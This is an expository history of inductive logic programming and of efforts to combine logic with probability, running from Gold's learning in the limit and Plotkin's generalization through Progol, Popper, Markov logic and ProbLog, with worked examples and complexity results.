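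## 1967 to the present: Learning rules in logic

McCarthy's advice taker was meant to learn by being told, and most logicists of the 1960s and 1970s likewise put off work on discovery. A few researchers instead studied how a program could infer a general formula from particular facts, and they developed a theory of learning that drew almost nothing from the perceptron.

### Learning in the limit

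In "Language Identification in the Limit" (1967), E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of strings and asked what it would take to learn one from examples. The learner knows a class of candidate languages. It receives an endless sequence of data about one of them and guesses which one after each item. The learner has identified the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold set no deadline, and the learner doesn't have to know that it has succeeded.

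Some classes are learnable only with negative examples. Suppose the candidates are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers, and the learner receives only members of the right set. An opponent can repeat 0 until the learner guesses {0}, then repeat 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, and continue this way forever. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it has failed to learn that finite set. If it makes all of them, it has received every natural number and changed its guess infinitely often, so it never identifies the full set. The same argument applies to the regular languages, one of the simplest classes in formal language theory, because they include all the finite languages and some infinite ones.

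If the data also include labelled non-members, a crude method works for far richer classes. The learner lists the candidates in a fixed order and always names the first one that fits all the data so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of the right one differs from it on some string, and that string eventually appears in the data and rules the wrong candidate out. Rule learners usually get their negative examples from the closed-world assumption, so they avoid Gold's obstacle, but the right candidate may come after more others than any computer could test. Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), a set of Berkeley course notes, describes Gold's definition as a popular model of learning until the 1980s and treats its limitations as a motivation for the model that replaced it.

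### The least general generalization

Around 1970 Gordon Plotkin, a doctoral student at Edinburgh, found a way to compute a general formula from examples without going through a list. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* credits Plotkin's colleague Robin Popplestone with the idea that, since unification is useful in deduction, its opposite might be useful in induction. Unification makes two expressions identical by filling in their variables. Given two expressions, Plotkin looked for the most specific expression that has both as instances, which he called their least general generalization. John Reynolds independently described the same operation.

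The method compares two expressions from the outside in. Where they have the same symbol, it keeps the symbol. Where they differ, it writes a variable, and it uses the same variable whenever the same pair of terms comes up again. Take two facts:

```
likes(ann, dog_of(ann))
likes(bob, dog_of(bob))
```

Both facts start with `likes`, which stays. Their first arguments, `ann` and `bob`, differ, so X replaces them. Their second arguments both start with `dog_of`, which also stays, and X replaces `ann` and `bob` inside it because they are the same pair as before. The result is `likes(X, dog_of(X))`, or "everyone likes their own dog". Using a new variable each time would give `likes(X, dog_of(Y))`, or "everyone likes everyone's dog", which also covers both facts but is more general than necessary.

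Plotkin extended the operation to rules, treating each rule as a clause, which is a set of literals. One clause subsumes another, and counts as at least as general, if some substitution turns its literals into a subset of the other's. His thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, proves that any two clauses have a least general generalization under subsumption.

To use background knowledge, the learner attaches all the known facts to each example as conditions and then generalizes. In the family with twelve parent facts, two examples might be that Alice is Dave's grandparent and that Ivan is Karl's. Pairing parent(alice, bob) with parent(ivan, eve) gives parent(X, Z), and pairing parent(bob, dave) with parent(eve, karl) gives parent(Z, Y). These are the two conditions of the grandparent rule. But each of the twelve parent facts pairs with all twelve, so the result has 12 × 12 =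 144 conditions, and the learner still has to work out which of the other 142 it can drop. A third example would raise the total to 1,728. Sammut notes that if the background contains general rules as well as facts, the result may not be finite.

Subsumption also handles recursion badly. Let f(x) be the number after x, and take these two clauses:

```
q(f(f(a))) :- q(a).
q(f(b))    :- q(b).
```

The rule `q(f(X)) :- q(X)` entails both, because applying it twice gives the first. But Plotkin's operation returns `q(f(Y)) :- q(X)`, which loses the link between the two numbers. The operation compares symbols, so it can't detect that a rule has to apply twice. Researchers accepted this defect because a program can always determine whether one clause subsumes another, though sometimes slowly, whereas no algorithm can decide entailment between clauses in general.

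### Learning as debugging

*An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) combined logic programs with Gold's criterion. Shapiro's Model Inference System, written in Prolog, follows Karl Popper's account of science as conjectures and refutations. It starts with an empty theory, takes one example at a time, and repairs the theory whenever an example conflicts with it.

Suppose the theory contains the correct grandparent rule and a bad definition of "parent":

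```
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
parent(X, Y)      :- mother(X, Z).
```

The second rule makes every mother a parent of everybody. Since Alice and Helen are both mothers, the theory implies that Alice is Helen's parent and Helen is Frank's parent, and therefore that Alice is Frank's grandparent. The user rejects this conclusion, so at least one rule must be false. To find it, the system works back through the derivation and prompts the user to confirm or deny that Alice is Helen's parent. The user denies it. Since Alice is a mother, the second rule has led from a true statement to a false one, so that rule is false. If the user had confirmed both parent statements, the grandparent rule would have been the false one.

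The system removes the false rule. When the theory then cannot derive some true fact, the system adds a refinement of a rule it has rejected. A refinement adds a condition, fills in a variable or makes two variables the same. Making Z the same as Y turns the false rule into the correct rule `parent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y)`.

Shapiro proved that with a sufficiently general way of refining rules, the system identifies the target theory in the limit. But the proof doesn't make the search efficient, and Sammut considers this inefficiency the main practical drawback. The system also needs a user who can answer its questions.

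### Progol and the bottom clause

In 1991 Stephen Muggleton named the field inductive logic programming. Its task, as in the grandparent example, is to find a hypothesis H that together with the background knowledge B entails every positive example and no negative one. Muggleton's earlier programs had run resolution backwards or used Plotkin's operation. His Progol system (1995) used a simpler idea, inverse entailment. If B and H together entail E, then B, H and ¬E can't all be true, so B and ¬E together entail ¬H. The program has B and ¬E, so it can use ordinary deduction to find candidates for H.

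It first chooses a positive example, such as grandparent(alice, dave), and adds its negation to the background. It then collects all the individual facts that follow. The negation of all these facts together is the bottom clause, the most specific rule that accounts for the example. In simple cases, this means making the example the conclusion and the relevant facts the conditions, and replacing names with variables.

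A mode declaration determines which facts are relevant. The declaration `parent(+person, -person)` allows parent conditions that start from a person already in the rule and lead to a child. Two such steps from Alice and Dave reach six facts, which give

```
grandparent(A, B) :-
    parent(A, C), parent(A, D), parent(B, E),
    parent(C, B), parent(C, F), parent(D, G).
```

A stands for Alice, B for Dave, C for Bob, and the remaining variables for Carol, Judy, Grace and Eve. This rule is far too specific, but it limits the search because Progol considers only rules that generalize it. Dropping conditions from it gives at most 2⁶ = 64 rules, whereas without such a limit there are infinitely many possible rules.

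The search starts from the most general rule and adds conditions from the bottom clause, using the other examples as a guide. With the ten positive and 100 negative examples, and Aleph's score of positives minus negatives, it could go like this:

| Conditions for grandparent(A, B) | Positives | Negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 100 | −90 |
| parent(A, C) | 10 | 70 | −60 |
| parent(A, C), parent(C, F) | 10 | 50 | −40 |
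| parent(A, C), parent(C, B) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Progol adds the best rule to its hypothesis, removes the positive examples that the rule covers, and repeats the process with one of the remaining positive examples. In this case no positive examples remain, so Progol stops.

Background rules also contribute to the bottom clause. In an example that Cropper and Dumančić adapt, the background contains the facts that an object is red and square, and the rules that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. The bottom clause then includes red, square, rectangle and polygon, so the learner can generalize from squares to polygons even though no fact states that the object is a polygon.

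### A test in chemistry

Most machine learning encodes each example as a fixed list of attributes, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. Molecules don't fit this format well, because they have different numbers of atoms and what matters may be how a few of those atoms connect. In logic, a molecule can be represented as a set of facts about its atoms and bonds.

Ross King, Muggleton, Ashwin Srinivasan and Michael Sternberg tested this advantage in a 1996 study of 230 nitro compounds, some of which cause mutations in bacteria. Earlier researchers had divided the compounds into 188 that suited regression and 42 that did not. Progol's rules were as accurate on the 188 as the best statistical and neural models, without the variables that experts had devised for those models. Progol was significantly more accurate on the 42 than linear regression, quadratic regression and a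 network trained by backpropagation (P < 0.025). Its theory for the 42 used a warning sign that chemists can look for, a double bond one step away from a five-membered aromatic ring.

The result on the 188 compounds is more impressive, because they had been chosen to suit Progol's competitors. The other 42 were a small set on which regression was already known to do badly. Still, the study showed that a rule learner could match numerical methods on real measurements and also produce a hypothesis that chemists could investigate. Cropper and Dumančić describe a later project, the Robot Scientist, that also automated the investigation. It used ILP to propose hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments itself, and interpreted the results. They say it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently.

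### How many examples are enough?

An induced rule doesn't follow logically from the examples, so it needs some other justification, as Muggleton and De Raedt acknowledge in *Inductive Logic Programming* (1994). Identification in the limit provides little, because it guarantees nothing about the learner's guess after, say, a hundred examples. In "A Theory of the Learnable" (1984), Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion that applies after a finite number of examples. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis has an error of at most ε on new cases from the same source as the examples. Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

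For a finite set of hypotheses, the number of examples needed is easy to derive. Assume that one hypothesis is exactly right and that the learner returns any hypothesis that fits all m examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than ε. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If there are |H| hypotheses, the probability that at least one bad one fits everything is at most |H| e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

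m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With a million hypotheses and ε = δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 20 × (13.816 + 2.996) ≈ 336.2, so 337 examples are enough. With a million times as many hypotheses, 613 are enough, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

The bound applies equally to rules, decision trees and networks whose weights have finitely many possible values. It is the closest thing so far to a common language for the two traditions, because it derives a statistical guarantee about error from a logical condition (the hypothesis fits every example). The guarantee requires independent examples, but the 110 pairs from the grandparent task all come from one family and share the same eleven people, so the bound doesn't show that the rule will hold in other families.

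The bound also implies that learning in an expressive language requires only a moderate number of examples, even when the set of possible rules is enormous. But finding a rule that fits the examples may take far too long, and the results on this problem for logic programs are mixed.

### Which logic programs can be learned efficiently?

In 1992 Sašo Džeroski, Muggleton and Stuart Russell proved that some definitions made of determinate clauses are PAC-learnable. In a determinate clause, each new variable has at most one possible value once the earlier variables have theirs. "Y's mother" is determinate, while "a child of X" is not, because Alice has two children. The proof applies to definitions that have a fixed number of clauses, contain no recursion or function symbols, and limit the length of chains of new variables. It also assumes that the source of examples meets a technical condition.

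The proof turns the problem into an ordinary table. If every variable has a single value, the learner can work out in advance who Y's mother is, who her mother is, and so on. Each possible condition is then true or false of each example and can have its own column. A standard learner for attribute tables can then learn the rule from this table. So this class is tractable largely because it doesn't need what distinguishes relational learning from table-based learning.

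Jörg-Uwe Kietz proved in 1993 that if either of two of these restrictions, determinacy and the limit on the chains, is dropped, an efficient learner could also solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no efficient algorithm. Without determinacy, it could solve the satisfiability problem for propositional logic, which is NP-complete, even if every relation has only two places and new variables are only one step from the conclusion. With determinacy but no limit on the chains, it could solve a problem about finite automata that is thought to be even harder.

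The grandparent rule is not determinate in either direction, since a person has two parents and can have several children. It is still easy to learn because it has only two conditions, so a program can try every pair. Kietz's results concern rules with no fixed limit on length.

In 1995 William Cohen drew a similar boundary for recursive programs. A single determinate clause with a fixed number of recursive calls can be learned efficiently if its variable chains are short. If the number of recursive calls or recursive clauses is unlimited, learning is as hard as problems that cryptographers rely on. These hardness results hold whatever form the learner's answer takes, so training a neural network instead of searching for a rule would not avoid them.

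Given these theorems, nobody should expect one efficient method for learning arbitrary programs in an expressive logic. But the theorems concern worst cases, and training neural networks is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three threshold units is NP-complete. In practice, gradient descent still often finds good weights, whereas rule learners have had to restrict their languages or find better ways to prune the search.

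### Recursion and invented predicates

Many useful definitions need recursion. Without it, a program that defines which places are reachable on a map needs a separate rule for routes of one road, two roads, three roads and so on. With recursion, it needs only two rules. A place is reachable if a road leads there directly, or if a road leads to some other place from which it is reachable. Progol and Aleph have difficulty learning such definitions because they learn one rule at a time, and Cropper and Dumančić point out that these systems need suitable examples of both the direct and the recursive case.

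Metagol, a system that Muggleton, Andrew Cropper and others developed in the 2010s, learns whole programs by trying to prove the examples. The user supplies metarules, which are rules with blanks for the predicates. The chain metarule is

`P(A, B) :- Q(A, C), R(C, B).`

To prove an example, Metagol fills in a metarule's blanks with known predicates. If none works, it makes up a new one and tries to define that with a metarule too. Researchers call this predicate invention, and ∂ILP's `pred1` was an example. Predicate invention makes programs shorter. Given only "mother" and "father", a learner without it needs four grandparent rules with a total of 12 literals, while Metagol needs three rules with a total of 7.

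One of Cropper and Dumančić's demonstrations shows how strongly the metarules affect what Metagol learns. Metagol is given a single example, that the list [i, l, p] should give p, and two background relations, `head` (the first item in a list) and `tail` (the list without its first item). With the chain metarule, it learns two rules. One defines an invented predicate that removes the first two items by applying `tail` twice. The other applies `head` to what is left, so the program returns the third item of any list. The user may have wanted the last item, which fits the example equally well, but that program is recursive and the chain metarule alone can't produce it. Metagol can learn from a single example here because the user had already excluded nearly every alternative.

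Invented predicates are most valuable when later tasks can reuse them. In a 2014 experiment by Dianhuan Lin and colleagues, Metagol learned programs for 17 string-editing tasks, starting with the easiest and adding each solution to its background knowledge. It solved three tasks that it could not solve when it learned each task separately. Connect Four is a harder case, because its rules are much shorter with the concept of a "line", which is defined by rows, columns and diagonals. When Cropper and Dumančić surveyed the field, no system was good enough at inventing such concepts to do well on a collection of similar games.

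### Learning from failures

Several other systems hand the search to a solver. They use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy all the rules. ASPAL (2011) writes out every rule that its mode declarations allow, attaches a switch to each, and has the solver find the smallest set of switches that yields all the positive examples and no negative ones. The method is simple and guarantees a shortest program, but the list of rules soon becomes too long.

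ILASP followed in 2014 and learns answer set programs. These programs can express choices, prohibitions and exceptions, such as `flies(A) :- bird(A), not penguin(A)`. In *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, Rader and Russo (2025) cite a proof, co-authored by Russo, that learning such programs includes the other forms of ILP as special cases. They add that systems with more restricted languages tend to run faster.

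Popper, which Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced in 2021, generates one candidate program at a time instead of writing out all the rules in advance. It tests each candidate in Prolog and turns each failure into a constraint on later ones. In the grandparent task, it might first try parent(X, Y) as the only condition. This rule entails none of the ten positive pairs, and adding conditions to a rule never makes it entail more pairs, so Popper rules out every rule that adds conditions to this one. If it next tries parent(X, Z), the rule entails 70 wrong pairs. Adding rules to a program never removes a conclusion, so Popper rules out every program that contains this rule, but it can still try versions of the rule with further conditions.

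If a rule with one condition entails no positive example, Popper can discard every rule that contains that condition. With 20 possible conditions, one such failure removes a third of the 3.5 billion possible rules. Popper also tries small programs before large ones, so its solution is as short as possible. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes how newer versions save any program that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, then look for the smallest combination that covers all the positive examples.

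A variant of Popper called MaxSynth can also handle wrong labels, by minimizing the number of literals plus the number of errors. Suppose again that an informant wrongly lists Alice as Judy's grandparent. The correct rule has three literals and gets only this pair wrong, for a total of 4. Adding a four-literal rule for great-grandparents would fit the pair but produce three new errors, for a total of 10, so MaxSynth keeps the correct rule alone.

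### Recent results

Much recent progress has been in speed. Many candidate rules are the same rule with its variables renamed, and a rule with five auxiliary variables can have up to 5! = 120 such copies. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* adds constraints that exclude many of these duplicates. In the best case, this cut Popper's solving time from over an hour to 17 seconds.

Researchers have also found new uses for rule learners. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper, which it calls the state of the art, to learn reusable rules from demonstrations of a robot task, then uses those rules to constrain the robot's planner. *Inductive First-Order Formula Synthesis by ASP* (2026) applies a similar loop to software verification, to find formulas that stay true however a system runs. In *Reason Popper-ly*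 (2026), Popper learns a table of which relation results from combining two others, and a program uses the table to check a language model's reasoning steps. An entry might record that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The entries contain no variables, so this application uses Popper's search but not its ability to learn general rules.

Rule learners for large, incomplete databases increasingly have neural components. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025) compare two recent systems on WN18RR, a test in which a program predicts missing links between words. NCRL, which uses a recurrent neural network to choose how to combine relations, does better than DFORL, which converts relational facts into vectors and restricts the form of its rules. Delvecchio et al. attribute the difference mainly to NCRL's ability to infer relationships between meanings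 when the data lack inverse relations.

### What people still have to supply

Someone has to choose the vocabulary, because predicate invention can only add concepts that the system can build from what it has. If a user of Metagol left out `tail`, the system couldn't reach the third item of a list. Each extra relation enlarges the search, so adding every one that might be useful doesn't solve the problem. With the chain metarule, two relations allow four definitions of a target predicate and a hundred allow 10,000, even before the learner combines rules or invents predicates.

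Someone also has to specify what kinds of rule the system should consider, using mode declarations, metarules or similar limits. Cropper and Dumančić regard this as one of the main obstacles to wider use of ILP. A single wrong argument type can prevent the system from finding the right rule, and they write that "you often need a PhD in ILP" to use the tools. Rader and Russo found that systems combining answer set programming with neural networks also depend on handwritten knowledge and tightly restricted searches.

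The data usually have to be in symbolic form already. Popper can learn the definition of a grandparent from a list of parents, but not from photographs. The robot study relies on a separate mechanism that converts each arrangement of objects into true statements about it. Differentiable ILP can work with uncertain input from a neural network, though only for short programs over finite sets of facts.

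Most ILP systems also treat every background fact as certain. A weather record, for example, is either true or false, and the user cannot give it a 90% chance of being true. This matters more as systems learn over longer periods, because a rule learned in one task becomes background knowledge for the next, and the system treats it as certain even if it is slightly wrong.

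## 1986 to the 2010s: Joining logic with probability

By the late 1980s AI researchers had a good method for reasoning about uncertain facts, the Bayesian network, but it wasn't a logic. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In a standard example, a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and the neighbours Mary and John may hear it and call the owner. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of a complete situation, and adding up the probabilities of the relevant situations answers any question about the variables.

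But the list of variables is fixed. If a third neighbour moves in, someone has to add new nodes, even if this neighbour behaves exactly like Mary and John. First-order logic needs only one rule, that any neighbour who hears the alarm will call, but it treats the rule and the facts as certain. Frisch and Haddawy (1994) describe a long-standing rift in AI between logic-based and probability-based ways of representing knowledge, and trace the interest in bridging it to a paper by Nils Nilsson.

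### Probabilities for sentences

In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) defined the probability of a sentence using possible worlds. In each possible world, every sentence under discussion is either true or false. The worlds have probabilities that add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

Suppose "the alarm is ringing" has probability 0.9 and "if the alarm is ringing, Mary calls" has probability 0.8. The conditional is false only if the alarm rings and Mary doesn't call, so that case has probability 0.2. This leaves 0.7 for the case in which the alarm rings and Mary calls. The remaining 0.1 belongs to worlds in which the alarm is silent, and the premises don't settle whether Mary calls in those. The probability that she calls is therefore somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8. In general,

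p(P → Q) + p(P) − 1 ≤ p(Q) ≤ p(P → Q).

If both premises have probability 1, so does the conclusion, which is ordinary entailment. Otherwise, the premises usually give only a range for the conclusion's probability. Nilsson suggested choosing a single value by maximum entropy, which adds as little information as possible. In this example, maximum entropy splits the remaining 0.1 equally and gives 0.75.

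The number of worlds is a more serious problem. Fifty independent sentences have 2⁵⁰ combinations of truth values, or about 10¹⁵. Nilsson thought most real problems would be far too large to solve directly, so he proposed approximations.

### Random birds and Tweety

Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* (1990) made precise the difference between the probabilities in "90% of birds fly" and "Tweety probably flies." The first is spread over objects. If nine of the ten birds in a zoo can fly, a bird picked at random flies with probability 0.9. That probability doesn't apply to Tweety, a particular bird that either flies or doesn't. The probability that Tweety flies is a degree of belief, spread over possible worlds, in some of which Tweety flies.

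Nilsson's probabilities are degrees of belief, so the probability of a general rule is not the proportion of cases that follow it. Giving "all birds fly" a probability of 0.9 means being 90% sure that there are no exceptions. Someone who knows that penguins can't fly should give that sentence a probability of 0, even if they accept that 90% of birds fly.

Halpern showed that one logic can include both kinds of probability, but deriving a degree of belief from a statistic takes a further assumption. If all we know about Tweety is that he is one of the zoo's birds, 0.9 seems the right degree of belief, but the statistic alone doesn't entail it. Halpern, Fahiem Bacchus and others studied several assumptions that would justify this step, such as treating all worlds that fit the known facts as equally likely.

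These logics are much harder to reason in than first-order logic. First-order logic is undecidable, but a program can still list all its valid formulas, those true in every situation. In *Decidability and expressiveness for first-order logics of probability*, Abadi and Halpern (1989) proved that no program can do this in general once probabilities are added. A single two-place predicate such as "parent" is enough to make it impossible when the probability is over objects, and a single one-place predicate such as "flies" is enough when it is over possible worlds.

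The original proofs relied on adding and multiplying probabilities. Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026), in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, proved that the same difficulty remains in fragments without either operation. Their proof uses a grid of events, no two of which can occur together, with a row and a column for each natural number. Any set of pairs of numbers then corresponds to a combination of cells, and a pair belongs to the set if the overlap between its cell and that combination has a probability above zero. Formulas that only compare probabilities can therefore express statements about arithmetic, and no program can list all the true formulas.

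Abadi and Halpern also found that both logics become decidable if the number of objects has a fixed limit. Most practical systems since then have worked with a finite list of objects.

### Markov logic

The systems that followed belong to statistical relational learning, the study of models that attach probabilities or weights to logical statements about objects and their relations. *Markov Logic Networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) describes one of the simplest, Markov logic, which gives each first-order formula a numerical weight. A world that violates a formula is impossible in ordinary logic, but in Markov logic it is only less probable, and the higher the formula's weight, the less probable it is.

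The probability of a world x is

P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x)),

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of its groundings that are true in x. Z is the sum of the exponential over all worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With one person and the rule "smokers get cancer" at a weight of 1.5, there are four possible worlds. The rule holds in three of them, each of which gets e¹·⁵ ≈ 4.48. The fourth gets e⁰ = 1, so Z ≈ 3 × 4.48 + 1 ≈ 14.45.

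| Smokes | Has cancer | Rule holds | exp(wn) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| no | yes | yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 0.07 |

If the person smokes, only the last two worlds are possible, and the probability of cancer is 4.48/(4.48 + 1) ≈ 0.82. As the weight grows, this probability approaches 1, which is what the rule entails in ordinary logic. With more people, each additional smoker without cancer makes a world 4.48 times less probable, so the rule can have a few exceptions and still be useful.

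Markov logic can also use rules that contradict each other. The most probable worlds are those that break the fewest rules, with heavier rules counting for more. In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every formula, so one rule that conflicts with the others makes the whole collection useless.

But the weights are hard to interpret. In the table, the probability of smoking is only 0.38 because only a smoker can break the rule, although nobody intended the rule to discourage smoking. Richardson and Domingos compensate by giving each predicate a weight of its own. Writing the same rule twice makes no difference in ordinary logic, but in Markov logic it doubles the weight and raises the probability of cancer for a smoker from 0.82 to 0.95. In *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues (2020) point out that adding a formula that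 resolution derives from two weighted rules also changes the probabilities, in ways that are hard to predict.

### Probabilistic logic programs

Another way to add probabilities to a logic program is to keep the rules certain and make only some of the facts uncertain. Sato's *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (1995) defined what such a program means. Chance determines which uncertain facts are true, and the rules then determine everything else, as in an ordinary logic program. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations of facts from which it follows. Sato and Yoshitaka Kameya later pointed out that this definition covers hidden Markov models and probabilistic grammars as well as Bayesian networks.

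The language ProbLog uses this definition and treats the uncertain facts as independent. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024), in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, translate the alarm example into ProbLog. Without John, it is

```
0.1::burglary.
0.05::earthquake.
0.3::hears_alarm_mary.

alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
calls_mary :- alarm, hears_alarm_mary.
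```

The three uncertain facts can be true or false in eight combinations. Mary calls in three of them:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Mary hears | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.0285 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0135 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015 |

The probability that Mary calls is the sum, 0.0435. The proof through the burglary has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and the one through the earthquake has probability 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. Adding the probabilities of these two proofs instead would give 0.045, which is too high because it counts the combination with both a burglary and an earthquake twice.

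We can also use the same table to reason from effects to causes. If Mary calls, the probability of a burglary is (0.0285 + 0.0015)/0.0435 ≈ 0.69. If the owner then learns of an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.0015/(0.0135 + 0.0015) = 0.1, because the earthquake already explains the call. Ordinary deduction can't revise a conclusion this way, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

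ProbLog rules can also contain variables, so a single rule can apply to many people, which the Bayesian network did not allow. Replacing Mary's fact and rule with `0.3::hears_alarm(X) :- neighbour(X)` and `calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X)` covers every neighbour, and adding another takes only one more fact.

### Counting worlds

Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all the truth assignments that satisfy a formula, and many systems reduce queries to it. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (2013) describes how to convert a ProbLog program, together with a query and any observations, into a weighted formula. A conditional probability is then the ratio of two weighted counts, as in the burglary calculation.

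If every weight is 1, the task is to count the satisfying assignments. This is the standard example of a #P-complete problem, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting is at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists, because a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. For example, (a ∨ b) ∧ (b ∨ c) ∧ (c ∨ d) contains no negations, so it is true when every variable is true, but no efficient algorithm is known for counting the assignments that satisfy formulas of this type.

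Solvers often avoid listing the assignments by rewriting the formula. Mary calls if she hears the alarm and there is either a burglary, or no burglary but an earthquake. These two alternatives exclude each other, so their probabilities can safely be added:

0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.0435.

Rewriting a formula in such a form is called knowledge compilation, and it produces a circuit of additions and multiplications. Compilation may take a long time and produce an enormous circuit, but afterwards each new set of probabilities needs only one pass through it. Belle also describes an extension to continuous quantities such as temperature, which integrates the weights over regions instead of adding them.

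Lifted inference saves work in a different way, by treating interchangeable objects as a group. Consider the rule that every friend of a smoker smokes. For n people there are n statements about who smokes and n² about who considers whom a friend (including themselves). With 100 people, that makes 10,100 statements and 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ truth assignments. But only the number of smokers matters for the count. If k people smoke, the rule forbids the k(n − k) friendships from a smoker to a non-smoker and leaves the others open. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore

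Σₖ C(n, k) × 2^(n² − k(n − k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k smokers. For two people this gives 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 of the 64 assignments. For 100 people it takes 101 terms, and the solver never has to ground the rule.

This works only if the people are interchangeable. Detailed information about who is friends with whom distinguishes them, so the solver may have to consider them one by one again. Paul Beame, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved in 2015 that some rules, written as formulas with three variables, almost certainly have no such shortcut.

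### Learning the weights and the rules

The simplest learning task is to find the weights for rules that someone has already written. In Markov logic, the slope of the log-likelihood for each weight is

nᵢ(data) − E[nᵢ],

the number of true groundings in the data minus the number the model expects. Suppose the smoking rule holds for 93 of 100 people. With a weight of 0, all four worlds are equally likely and the model expects the rule to hold for 75. Since 93 is more than 75, the learner raises the weight, and it stops at about 1.49, where the model expects 93. If the data are complete, the likelihood has no inferior peaks at which the learner could get stuck, which is an advantage over a layered neural network.

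Calculating the expected number is slow because it requires running inference after every change of the weights. Richardson and Domingos estimated that training this way on a database about one university department would take 20 to 400 days, even with sampling. Training took 16 minutes after they switched to the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each fact when all the related facts are known.

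In a probabilistic logic program, the uncertain facts are often unobserved. Sato used expectation maximization (EM), which fills in the missing facts with their current probabilities and then re-estimates those probabilities. Suppose Mary called on 100 of 1,000 nights and nobody recorded the burglaries. Under the program's current probabilities, a burglary has probability 0.69 on a night with a call and 0.073 on a night without one. That makes about 69 + 66 = 135 expected burglaries, so the estimated probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.135. EM updates the other probabilities too and repeats the process until they stop changing. Determining whether burglaries are common or Mary's hearing is good requires observations other than her calls.

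Learning the rules themselves is harder. Richardson and Domingos used CLAUDIEN, an ILP system that isn't limited to Horn clauses, and then learned weights for the rules it found. They compared the results with handwritten rules on the university database, which has 2,707 objects and 3,380 true facts out of about 4.1 million possible ones. Four volunteers had written 96 formulas about the department, such as "if a student is an author of a paper, so is her advisor". Many of these are only usually true, and together they are inconsistent. The task was to predict who advised whom in one research area after training on the other four. A perfect ranking of the candidate pairs would score 1:

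| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Handwritten rules with learned weights | 0.215 |
| Handwritten and CLAUDIEN's rules with learned weights | 0.152 |
| CLAUDIEN's rules with learned weights | 0.035 |
| Handwritten rules without weights | 0.059 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier | 0.054 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 |

The combination of logic and probability did several times better than either alone, and it still did best when the program also had to infer who was a student and who was a professor. Its absolute score was low, which Richardson and Domingos attribute partly to gaps in the database, and the test covered only one department. More importantly, the success depended on the volunteers' rules. Adding CLAUDIEN's rules made the predictions worse, and CLAUDIEN's rules on their own did worse than the volunteers' rules without weights.

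### Why it stayed a specialism

This work came closer to uniting the two traditions in theory than anything before it. Richardson and Domingos proved that Markov logic can represent any probability distribution over finitely many discrete variables and includes first-order entailment over a finite domain as a limiting case. *Markov Logic*, by Domingos, Kok and colleagues, lists successful applications, such as extracting information from text and recognizing when two database records refer to the same thing, but most machine learning researchers never adopted these methods.

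One reason was the amount of computation inference required, which researchers are still trying to reduce. Grounding can turn one rule into millions, and the system then has to count or sample the worlds they allow. Some systems, such as Probabilistic Soft Logic, made inference easier by allowing statements to be partly true and treating "and" and "or" as numerical functions. But this changes the logic. As De Raedt and colleagues point out, one common version of "and" gives two half-true statements a joint value of 0, the same as if one were false.

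Learning rules took a lot of computation for a related reason. Progol can score a candidate rule by counting the examples it covers. In Markov logic, a new rule can change the best weights for all the existing ones, so scoring each candidate accurately requires training the weights again. This adds probabilistic inference to a search that was already difficult. In practice, people often wrote the rules by hand, although machine learning was supposed to save them that work.

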